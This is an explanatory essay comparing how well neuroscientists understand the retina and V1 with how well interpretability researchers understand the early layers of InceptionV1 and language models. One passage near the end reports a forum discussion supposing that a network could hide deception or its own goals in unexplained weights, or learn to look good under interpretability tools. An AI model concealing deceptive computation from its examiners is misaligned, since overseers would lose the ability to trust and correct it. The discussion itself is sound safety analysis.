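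Cadena and colleagues had found that the best models of V1 needed at least four nonlinear steps, and concluded that researchers should stop thinking of V1 as a bank of edge filters. Du and colleagues got their 56% on the same neurons with a simpler model that had two convolutional layers. V1 is still more than a bank of filters, but the number of steps needed seems to have depended on how the models were built.

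In the two-layer models, the first layer could shrink to 16 filters with little loss of accuracy. Some were centre-surround filters and others responded to oriented stripes, like the cells that Kuffler, Hubel and Wiesel had described. The second layer needed about 320 kinds of feature to cover the whole population, and making it smaller reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the model's variety therefore lay in how it combined the familiar filters, though the layers of a fitted model aren't stages of the brain.

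Du and colleagues fitted a separate model to each neuron, and these models needed an average of only 32 second-layer features in mice and 7 in monkeys. The researchers could then trace how a neuron comes to respond to one texture wherever its details fall. In these models, most of this tolerance appeared at the last step, where the neuron adds up features over an area, rather than building up gradually from stage to stage, as is commonly thought. The small models predicted about as well as the large ones, and they were useful because researchers could inspect them.

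The figures of 51.6%, 56% and 73% should not be read as a record of steady progress, because the last comes from a different species, the mouse, and a different recording method. The mouse model was also trained on about 30,000 images, compared with about 5,000 for an earlier mouse model that reached 44%. Du and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to the additional images and cleaner recordings. Only the comparisons on the same neurons, 56% against 50% in monkeys and 73% against 31% in mice, are direct evidence that one model is better than another.

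*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a different measure, the correlation between a model's predictions and a neuron's average response. The study kept only neurons with a correlation above 0.4, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 but only 52% of those in V4, a deeper visual area. At a correlation of 0.4, a model explains only 16% of the variance in the averaged responses. The difference between V1 and V4 is consistent with deeper areas being harder to predict, but the models for the two areas used different networks, so depth may not be the only cause.

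The choice of measure can change which models look best. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* reports that models designed by hand can still match V1 better than deep neural networks do, based on brain scans of eight people.

More data has continued to improve models of the visual cortex. For *A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images*, Lin and Lee (2025) recorded 1,689 neurons in monkeys viewing 30,000 to 50,000 images, and used the recordings to build more accurate models. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) report that a large model of the mouse visual cortex can predict responses to new kinds of stimulus.

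A model can predict neurons' responses to natural images well and still not fully reproduce the results of simpler experiments. Prokop (2026), in *State-of-the-art DNN models of primary visual cortex only partially predict results*, simulated many classical experiments on a leading model of monkey V1 that had been fitted to natural scenes. The model reproduced several effects in outline, such as weaker responses when the surroundings of the receptive field also contained a pattern, but many effects were several times smaller than in real neurons. Retinal models had shown a similar limitation, as those fitted to noise failed to capture how cells respond to natural scenes.

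Knowledge of the retina gave V1 research a sound first step and some of its methods, including averaging the stimuli that precede spikes and fitting models to responses to natural scenes. The later steps required recordings in V1, and researchers can now predict the responses of many neurons there better than they can explain them. The same problem arises in V4, deeper in the visual cortex. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) write that the computations of the leading models "remain buried beneath millions of parameters", and they have been looking for much smaller models of V4.

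### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec wanted to know how powerful a computer would have to be to match a human brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina because it was among the best understood pieces of nervous tissue, and its function was "straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries". In his account, each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals differences in light over space or time, so its ganglion cell detects either an edge or motion. From his work on robot vision, he knew that a computer needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. He assumed ten detections per second:

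1,000,000 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that:

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ calculations per second

The calculation assumes that researchers know what the retina does, that a program which detects edges and motion does the same job, and that other brain tissue does a similar amount of computing for its size. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the retina a kind of Rosetta stone for relating nervous tissue to computation, but described the step from the retina to the whole brain as a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

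Carlsmith (2020) reviewed this estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He counted floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Deep networks could by then predict ganglion cells' responses to natural scenes, and he used two of them to make new estimates.

The first was a three-layer network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had fitted to salamander cells. Stephen Baccus, who worked on it, described it in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020). Every 10 milliseconds, the network makes a prediction from a 50-by-50-pixel patch at 40 time points. Each prediction takes about 187 million operations in the first layer, 10 million in the second and 11,000 in the third, so the network performs about 20 billion operations per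 second.

That figure is for one ganglion cell, but other cells can share the first two layers. If 2,500 cells share them, the total rises only to 22.4 billion operations per second, or about 10⁷ per cell. A million cells would then need 10¹³ operations per second. The second model Carlsmith used, a recurrent network that Batty and colleagues had fitted to primate cells, gives about 10⁸ per cell, or 10¹⁴ for the retina.

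Scaling up to the brain adds more uncertainty. Moravec later put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain about 75,000 times as heavy, but another estimate of 0.4 grams reduces the ratio to about 4,000. Carlsmith compared several possible ratios:

| Basis for scaling | Ratio of brain to retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the fitted networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
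| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The fitted networks therefore imply between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain.

#### Where the gap comes from

For the retina alone, the new estimates are 10,000 to 100,000 times as high as Moravec's, partly because he undercounted what the retina does. His two functions leave out, for example, correcting for a moving object's position, signalling a missing flash and adapting to the light level. The estimates also differ because the fitted networks reproduce the firing of particular cells, whereas Moravec's programs only had to extract similar information from an image.

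Moravec assumed ten results per second for each cell. The salamander network produces 100 and the primate network about 1,200, because predicting spikes requires finer timing. This accounts for roughly a factor of 10 of the difference in computation for the salamander network and 120 for the primate network. In both cases a factor of about 1,000 remains, because each result takes around 100,000 operations per cell instead of 100.

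Any estimate of how much of that factor of 1,000 comes from the omitted functions is a guess. If they made each result take ten times as much computation, a factor of 100 would remain unexplained. Carlsmith wrote that he would be somewhat surprised if Moravec's figures for edges and motion were right and the omitted functions alone raised the total by four or five orders of magnitude.

Some of the remaining computation is probably wasted. Baccus expected that his networks could be simpler if they included some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms. Carlsmith also noted that a network that classifies photographs about as well as people do needs roughly 10¹⁰ operations per second to process ten images a second. That is about half what the salamander network needs for 2,500 retinal cells and a much smaller image. Recognising an object presumably takes at least as much computation as the first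 stage of seeing it, which suggests that the salamander network is inefficient.

Carlsmith called the new figures weak evidence. They depended heavily on choices such as how many cells share a network. If only ten cells shared the salamander network, as in a typical experiment, the retina estimate based on it would rise from 10¹³ to about 2 × 10¹⁵. The networks also covered a narrow range of stimuli and didn't adapt to changes in light. Nobody knew how large a network has to be for a given accuracy, or how much accuracy the brain needs. Carlsmith was also reluctant to rely on a few studies that he hadn't examined in depth.

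He gave more weight to estimates based on counts of neurons and synapses, which ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. Moravec's 10¹⁴ lies inside that range, so his answer may be reasonable. But the retina provides little support for it, because his calculation depended on an incomplete list of the retina's functions and an untested assumption about the rest of the brain.

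### Why peripheral systems are better understood

In his interview with Open Philanthropy, Markus Meister said that the retina is probably the best understood part of the brain, and that sensory and motor systems in general are much better understood than the parts in between. He said this is because experimenters fully control the input to a sensory system, can measure the output of a motor system very accurately, and know in both cases that what they are measuring matters. When they record spikes in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, it is unclear which aspects of the spikes are essential and which are accidents of how the system works.

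The retina's function is also fairly clear. It provides all the visual input to the brain, and information flows through it almost entirely in one direction. Meister doubted that researchers would succeed in assigning a neat function to each part of the inner brain, because those parts are so heavily interconnected that a signal injected into one turns up in many others.

V1 already has some of this problem. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which mice ran down a virtual corridor with identical landmarks at two positions. Their V1 cells responded differently to the same view depending on where the mouse seemed to think it was. In another experiment, human V1 filled in an orientation missing from a sequence of images. A model that takes only the current image as input can't predict either result.

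Baccus listed two main differences between the retina and the cortex. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, and it isn't clear that researchers can fit models with so many connections the way they fit models of the retina. He thought recurrence might be the trickier difference. A model without feedback works fairly well for the retina, but feedback between cortical areas could make the timing of spikes matter to within a millisecond. His retinal models average over 10 milliseconds, so they would miss such precise timing. He still expected that modellers could track the timing without simulating the chemistry of every cell.

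Carlsmith added that the retina is probably less plastic (experience changes it less) and that it specialises in one set of tasks. He found the difference in plasticity especially important. A fixed description of a circuit goes out of date if the circuit keeps learning.

Meister said there is "nothing particularly simplistic" about the retina compared with other neural circuits. It has many cell types and intricate wiring, and it probably uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on how hard it would be to simulate the brain.

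Baccus also said that many things people thought happened in the cortex happen first in the retina, and perhaps only there. The mild orientation preferences of ganglion cells are a small example. This is a reason to study early stages carefully even if later ones turn out to be different. Someone who underestimates the retina will look for its computations in the wrong place, and may build a theory of how the cortex computes something it receives from the retina.

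He thought the cortex probably performs many similar computations, such as removing correlations and adjusting to changes in its input. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020), the Stanford neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky went further and said that researchers discover in the brain what they learned about the retina 20 to 40 years earlier. His example was the importance of different cell types, which retina researchers recognised a couple of decades before the idea became widely accepted for the cortex. He admitted that he is biased as a retina expert, and cases that fit such a pattern are easier to notice than cases that don't. But he concluded only that the retina provides a reasonable first guess about what researchers will need to understand elsewhere, which recordings can then confirm or refute.

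He was also less satisfied than Meister with the state of retinal research. His laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he still thought that researchers were "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code under every condition. So people were using the retina as a model for the rest of the brain even though they had not fully explained it.

Carlsmith discussed a more general problem with using successes as evidence. The fact that simple models work for three circuits doesn't show that they will work for the next three, which may remain unmodelled because simple models can't capture them. His other well-understood examples were a group of about 30 neurons that controls rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach, and a circuit that helps locusts avoid collisions. Both are close to an animal's muscles or senses.

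Carlsmith thought it plausible that researchers had succeeded with the retina because its inputs and outputs were easier to identify and measure, rather than because its neurons needed simpler models. The recent work on V1 partly supports him, since more images and cleaner recordings produced much better predictions. But better recordings address only some of Meister's reasons, because researchers can't learn from them which aspects of a deep area's activity matter or what the area is for.

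## How well the early layers of artificial networks are understood

The argument from early layers starts from the premise that researchers understand those layers. Vision researchers believed for decades that they understood the retina, while their account was missing whole functions. InceptionV1 is the best artificial network for testing the premise because researchers have examined its first five layers (counting each module as one) neuron by neuron.

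### A catalogue of 1,056 neurons

In 2020 Olah's team published a catalogue of every neuron in these layers. They used generated images, photographs and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to sort the neurons into families whose members seemed to detect variants of the same thing.

| Layer | Neurons | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| 2 | 64 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast at less exact positions |
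| 3 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 (mixed3a) | 256 | Curves, high-low frequency detectors, small circles, triangles |
| 5 (mixed3b) | 480 | Cleaner curves, object boundaries, spirals, fur, crude heads |

A Gabor filter responds to a short piece of edge or stripe at one orientation. The team had found Gabor filters in the first layer of every vision network they had looked at, though InceptionV1's are unusually messy. Complex Gabors, the second-layer neurons mentioned earlier, respond to an edge whichever side is dark. They also tolerate small shifts in its position, as complex cells in the visual cortex do.

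High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their patch of the image and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. That combination often marks the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background, and boundary detectors in the fifth layer use it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts this family with curve detectors, which were expected because neuroscientists had already found them in animals. The researchers were able to find this unexpected feature because they looked at every neuron and inferred what it did from photographs and optimised images. Most retinal physiologists, by contrast, had tested a sample of cells with stimuli chosen in advance.

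The team called the catalogue's families ad hoc, and suspected that some were real groups while others were just convenient. Many neurons in the fifth layer have no simple description. Some seem to be partway towards detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

A family's name can also mislead readers about what its neurons are for. Later neurons, for example, seem to use the triangle detectors mostly to detect several edges at once. Automatic labels have the same problem. One method matched neurons with labelled objects and linked neuron 372 of mixed3b most closely to cats, but the neuron appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

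The catalogue therefore organizes the 1,056 neurons more than it explains them. The team compared the picture they used for each neuron to a variable name in a computer program, which helps a reader follow the program but doesn't describe everything the variable does. They studied a few families of neurons in much more detail.

### How the network builds a curve

Curve detectors are the best example. The third layer joins short edges into lines and tiny curves, the fourth combines these into small curve detectors, and the fifth has ten cleaner ones.

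The step from the fourth layer to the fifth is easy to read from the weights. A fifth-layer curve neuron takes input from a 5-by-5 grid of positions, so it has 25 weights for each fourth-layer neuron. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights from a small curve detector of the same orientation lie along an arc with the shape of the larger curve, so small curves of that orientation excite the neuron when they appear along the arc. Small curves of the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same positions.

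The inhibition has a plausible purpose. Fourth-layer curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, and the fifth-layer ones don't. Suppose a curve passes through five positions, and at each one the matching detector has an activity of 1 and the opposite detector an activity of 0.3. With weights of 1 and −1, the fifth-layer neuron receives

5 × 1 − 5 × 0.3 = 3.5

If the curve faces the other way, the two inputs trade places, the sum is −3.5, and the rectifier turns it into 0. Without the negative weights, the neuron would respond to the wrong curve with an activity of 1.5.

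The other nine curve neurons in the family have the same pattern of weights, rotated, so someone who has worked out one neuron has a good start on the rest.

### How far the curve detectors have been tested

Olah's team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Team member Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly each one excited a particular curve neuron. Images that strongly excited the neuron reliably contained a curve at about the right orientation. Drawn curves could raise its activity to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

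However, the neuron is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that excite it weakly contain no obvious curve. To judge how much these cases matter, the team weighted each case by the neuron's activity. For example, if a neuron has an activity of 20 on each of 10 curves and 1 on each of 90 other images, curves make up 10% of the cases but 69% (200/290) of the total activity. For the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its total activity.

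The other 45% may not reflect a separate function. When the team visualised which fourth-layer neurons had excited the curve neuron, many of the images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That check isn't fully independent, because many of those fourth-layer neurons are curve detectors themselves, so a picture made from what excites them will tend to look curved.

The most demanding test was to build the circuit from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using only the main ideas they had found in InceptionV1. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, its neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's do. This is strong evidence that they had found the main algorithm, but weaker evidence about the many small weights they left out, which might matter more in photographs than in drawings.

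Some details remained unexplained. The neurons respond slightly more if short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb, and the team had several hypotheses about why but didn't favour any of them. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also change a neuron's activity by several standard deviations. Someone who knew only that the neurons detect curves wouldn't have predicted either effect.

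### The missing curve detectors

The ten neurons also left gaps, ranges of orientation in which none of them responded strongly to curves. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, partly filled these gaps. Olah's team had plotted the gaps in 2020 but had no tool to examine them.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features spread over several neurons. She trained one on each of the five layers, using about 5 billion samples of activity and two to eight times as many dictionary directions as neurons. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves that those neurons missed.

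The SAEs also split up some neurons with mixed responses. They split a second-layer neuron that the 2020 catalogue had left uncategorised into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabors. They split a double curve neuron into two single curve features and a remaining double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a fault of the method, so she trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger, as would be expected if she was right.

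She described the work as a very early report that gives examples rather than a systematic test. In the fourth and fifth layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, her SAEs covered only one parallel branch each, with half of the neurons in mixed3a and a fifth of those in mixed3b. She also interpreted the features from the inputs that excite them, and did not test what changes when a feature is removed.

So far, the new features have filled gaps in the earlier account rather than overturned it. The new curve features do the same job as the old neurons, at orientations where the 2020 plots already showed gaps. In the retina, by contrast, the later discoveries were cells whose jobs did not fit the filter account. A comparable surprise in InceptionV1 would be a group of fifth-layer features that did something quite unlike detecting shapes, textures, colours and parts of objects. Gorton's examples include nothing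 like that, but they come from a fairly small search.

Her results do change what researchers should count. If a neuron can contribute to several features and a feature can use several neurons, even a correct list of 1,056 neurons isn't a complete list of what the five layers represent.

### The first layers of language models

Many of a language model's tokens are fragments of words, so its first layers have to assemble them into words, which researchers call detokenizing. These layers also track each token's position in the text. Researchers have found neurons and SAE features that represent this position, and in GPT-2 the numbers the model adds to each token to mark its position form a spiral.

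Elhage and colleagues studied a simpler case, one-layer models with attention but no MLP. They found that much of what these models learn is three-token patterns with a gap after the first token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the model raises the score of "mind" as the next token. The researchers could read these patterns directly from the weights.

Researchers could also predict one of a one-layer model's mistakes. One set of weights in an attention head determines which earlier token it attends to, and another determines how that token affects the prediction. A head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must therefore also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in". Predicting errors as well as successes is a high standard for an explanation to meet. But a one-layer model's only layer is both its first and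 its last, so the result is better evidence about small models than about the early layers of large ones.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) provides a more direct test. The study is about how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line length, a format common in old emails, court rulings and source code.

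The task is harder than it sounds because no token is labelled with its length and nothing in the input marks the edge of the page. In the main example, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten more with its space and full stop. To predict a line break, the model has to estimate the current line's length, infer the limit from earlier lines, subtract to find the space left, and compare that with the length of a word it hasn't produced yet.

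Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at limits from 15 to 150 characters per line, in steps of 5. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every limit. The researchers then looked for the relevant features in a dictionary of 10 million features produced by a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but can cover several layers at once.

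#### The first two layers

Ten features tracked the number of characters since the last line break. One, for instance, was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widened as the count increased.

Attention heads in the first two layers produce the character count together. Each important head in the first layer makes a crude estimate, roughly by multiplying the number of tokens since the line break by an average length of four characters and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads are useful over different ranges. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%. The researchers called this the most complicated mechanism in the study.

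The model's average activity for each count from 1 to 150 traces a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variance. A simpler measurement would have suggested that the model stores the count as a position along a straight line. A linear probe, which reads the count off as a single weighted sum of the model's activity, had an R² of 0.985 after these layers. The probe, like the linear models of ganglion cells, scored well even though the description it suggested was wrong.

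#### Why the count is on a curve

The curve makes it possible to detect that the end of a line is near. Suppose the model represented a count of i characters by a point on a circle, at an angle of i × α:

v(i) = (cos iα, sin iα)

An attention head can rotate this point by a fixed amount, equivalent to ε characters, and compare it with the point for the line limit k. The result of the comparison is

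cos((k − i − ε)α)

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. If α is 2 degrees and ε is 5, a line with a limit of 50 gives the maximum of 1 at 45 characters, and a line with a limit of 100 gives it at 95. If the count were just a number, the head could only multiply it by the limit. That gives 2,250 for 45 characters out of 50 but 6,000 for 60 out of 100, where there is still plenty of room.

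On a plain circle the peak would be broad, since the first line would already score 0.64 at 20 characters. The real curve ripples through extra dimensions, which separates nearby counts more sharply. The model also uses several of these "boundary heads" with different offsets. With only one, it would struggle to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

The last step happens much deeper, about 90% of the way through the model. There the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

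#### How good the explanation is

Interventions supported the account. When the researchers removed the six-dimensional space from an early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another character count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed as they expected.

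Explaining one narrow skill in the part of the model nearest its input took a lot of work. The researchers' first attempt, which used probes and interventions without the dictionary, failed. They were looking for the wrong quantities in the wrong places, and didn't know, for instance, that the model represents the line limit only at line breaks. Even with the dictionary, they found dozens of features that vaguely concerned line breaks and couldn't tell them apart until they tested the features on text with controlled line lengths.

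They also left several questions open, including how the model combines earlier lines of different lengths into one limit and how it handles words made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up on models with public weights and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Automatically generated descriptions of the relevant features were sometimes wrong.

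### Features with a shape

The curve detectors and the character counts both involve a quantity that varies continuously, but an SAE can only produce a list of separate directions. In 2026 several researchers argued that these separate features are often fragments of a single manifold, which here means a curve or surface on which nearby points represent similar things.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applied a tool called a block-sparse featurizer to InceptionV1. It works like an SAE, but each item in its dictionary is a small group of directions, or block, that it can combine freely. A single block covered the full, continuous range of curve orientations. On this view, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features are samples from one continuous representation.

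The researchers then rotated drawn curves through 360 degrees and split the block's activity into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Fel and colleagues present the higher harmonics as a new discovery, and argue that these explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

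Part of this pattern follows from the tuning of the individual neurons. Suppose a family covers all orientations evenly, and each neuron's activity is max(cos θ, 0), where θ is the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation. The first harmonic then accounts for about 84% of the family's variance and the second for about 15%, although each neuron responds to only one range of orientations. Narrower tuning moves more of the variance to higher harmonics. The harmonics are a better summary of the family, but they don't necessarily reveal a function that the earlier account missed.

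In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that use the same small set of directions for every point on a manifold and SAEs that use a different direction for each part of it. The SAEs they trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B did something in between, which they call dilution, with many partly redundant directions covering overlapping regions. For years of the twentieth century, for example, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

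All the SAEs they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance in the model's activity. A researcher could therefore reconstruct the activity fairly accurately and label many individual features correctly without noticing that those features belong together. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the same work by Goodfire, the company behind it, gives the example of two features, one labelled as cold weather and the other as extreme heat, that lie at opposite ends of a single curve for temperature.

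The fragments aren't always arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, though some features split further according to the line limit. They call the drawback of fragments a "complexity tax", because the separate features describe the computation accurately but in a more complicated way than necessary.

Blocks have a practical advantage when a network has multidimensional features. Recording which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while recording which 30 of 3,000 separate directions are active takes about 239. A full description must also include the values and the remaining error, which Fel and colleagues counted when they compared the two methods on the vision model DINOv3. Blocks gave the shorter description at every dictionary size they tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions were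 usually best.

Block-sparse featurizers have some of the same problems as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested them on artificial data made from 128 known features, half of them straight and half curved. The best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for a single SAE direction. But some curved features were still split between two blocks, and which features split varied between training runs. Adding a rule that makes similar blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks.

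Much of this evidence doesn't come from early layers. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, studied layer 19 of a 32-layer model. The main cases from early layers are InceptionV1's curves and Haiku's character counts, where one variable is easy to vary and measure. It is harder to know what to vary for the neurons in mixed3b that have no simple description.

### How much is still unexplained

Researchers have no single figure for how much of InceptionV1's early activity they can explain. The 2020 catalogue names families of neurons but doesn't measure how well those names predict activity. The 55% figure for one curve neuron measures how often a label fits, so it isn't comparable with the variance scores for the retina. The line-length study explains one behaviour in detail but doesn't cover most of what Haiku's first layers do.

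The choice of inputs is less worrying than it was for the retina. Olah's team and Gorton used photographs from InceptionV1's training set, which contain the things the network learned to detect, whereas white noise doesn't contain the things the retina detects. But the hand-built curve circuit was compared with the original on drawings, and the main measurements of character counting used ordinary prose with artificial line breaks.

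When Gurnee and colleagues examined the same attention heads on a wider range of text, they found behavior that may not appear in ordinary prose. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. In records of changes to source code, these characters mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive mostly came from code.

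The explanation of the heads was right for prose but incomplete for code. The gap was small, and the researchers used it to make a successful prediction, but they wouldn't have found it by measuring accuracy on wrapped prose more carefully.

A participant in a 2020 online discussion of *Zoom In* raised a more serious version of this problem. Researchers might become very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained what mattered most, such as a tendency to deceive people or a part that pursues its own goals.

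One reply was that rebuilding a network from its explanation could be a remedy as well as a test. If people used the rebuilt network instead of the original, whatever the unexplained 5% did would be gone. The curve circuit is a small example, but it covers only one family of neurons and is far from a working image classifier.

Another participant thought that something as substantial as deception was unlikely to end up in the unexplained 5% by accident, and that a network would probably have to be deceptive already to hide it there. Researchers could therefore use their partial understanding during training to steer the network away from deception before it had any reason to hide. The participant acknowledged that training might instead teach the network to look good when examined with the tools, but expected this to be easier to deal with than deliberate concealment. Someone else doubted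 that an accident was so unlikely, since a network might compute something important in a way that is hard to untangle.

The retina gives some support to that doubt. Researchers took the object-motion cells for ordinary filters even though nothing was hiding them. Deception would presumably involve much more machinery than one type of cell, so the reply could still be right about deception. But the size of the unexplained share is a poor guide to its importance. Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activity and measured how well simple classifiers could still use it. Recognising and outlining objects hardly suffered when a fifth of the variance was lost, but estimating depth needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. An explanation that captured 85% of the variance could therefore be good enough for recognising and outlining objects but miss something that depth estimation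 depends on.

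## Whether explanations get worse with depth

Explanations of the first few layers are partial, but they could still be useful if the same tools worked equally well in deeper layers. Researchers can now check this directly by using language models to describe thousands of features at any layer and automatic tests to score the descriptions. The scores don't fall steadily with depth. Two studies found some of the weakest explanations in the middle of the network, and some scores are highest near the end.

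### Two ways to score a description

An input-side score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active. An output-side score measures how well the description predicts how amplifying the feature changes the model's output.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on words like "cat" and "kitten". To score a description of the feature, a language model writes prompts that fit the description and others that narrowly miss it. Coverage is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that don't. The description "animals" would have low coverage, because prompts about horses fit it without activating the feature. The description "the word kitten" would have low boundary rejection, because prompts about cats are near misses that activate the feature.

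Amplifying the same feature makes the model more likely to produce words like "cute" and "lovely". The output score is the share of this increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for words it covers that became less likely. Suppose amplification raises the model's score for "cute" by 3 points, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated word by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so its output score is 0.83. "Words that describe animals" covers the same 5 points but loses 1 for also covering "fierce", so its output score is 4/6, or 0.67.

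In this example, "cats" best describes the input and "affection" best describes the output. Liu and colleagues therefore write a separate description for each, plus a third that explains how the two are connected. A language model rates the connection from 1 to 5, and they call this rating the functional score.

### OpenAI's scores from 2023

In 2023, OpenAI researchers made the first large attempt to automate this work. They had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activity on other passages, word by word, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activity.

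OpenAI generated and scored descriptions of all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, although more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores were generally lower in later layers, and OpenAI suggested that these layers might be harder to explain. The method also worked worse on larger models.

This result fits the idea that explanations get worse with depth, but it has two other possible causes. The researchers scored single neurons, so later neurons may have done worse because more of them are polysemantic. The main score also tested only whether an explanation captured which inputs activate a neuron. A late neuron that makes a certain word more likely could have a clear effect on the output and still get a poor score.

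### Five layers of Gemma

Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by scoring SAE features from both sides. They took 50 features from each of five layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers. An AI agent wrote initial descriptions, then spent up to ten rounds checking their scores, gathering more evidence and revising them. The table gives the scores before and after revision, in that order.

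| Layer | Coverage | Boundary rejection | Output score | Functional score | Features that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 → 0.960 | 0.936 → 0.960 | 0.230 → 0.682 | 2.92 → 3.94 | 10% → 84% |
| 6 | 0.844 → 0.952 | 0.788 → 0.920 | 0.313 → 0.714 | 2.72 → 3.86 | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 0.840 → 0.948 | 0.804 → 0.900 | 0.276 → 0.664 | 2.94 → 3.92 | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 0.864 → 0.904 | 0.748 → 0.908 | 0.338 → 0.719 | 2.62 → 3.94 | 4% → 78% |
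| 24 | 0.864 → 0.940 | 0.736 → 0.940 | 0.468 → 0.697 | 3.68 → 4.28 | 14% → 90% |

Before revision, boundary rejection was best at layer 0 and worst at layer 24, so the first descriptions of deep features tended to be too broad. The initial output score showed the opposite trend and was twice as high at layer 24 as at layer 0.

Revision removed most of these differences. The final output scores were all between 0.66 and 0.72, and boundary rejection was at least 0.90 in every layer. Layer 24 had the highest functional score and the most features that passed every test. The differences among the other layers are too small to mean much, since ten percentage points is five features out of 50.

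The method transferred across these layers, but only because the agent kept working on the descriptions. Anyone who stopped at the first attempt would have concluded that input-side explanations get worse with depth. The final scores are probably somewhat too high, though, because the agent revised its descriptions using the same kinds of test that produced the scores.

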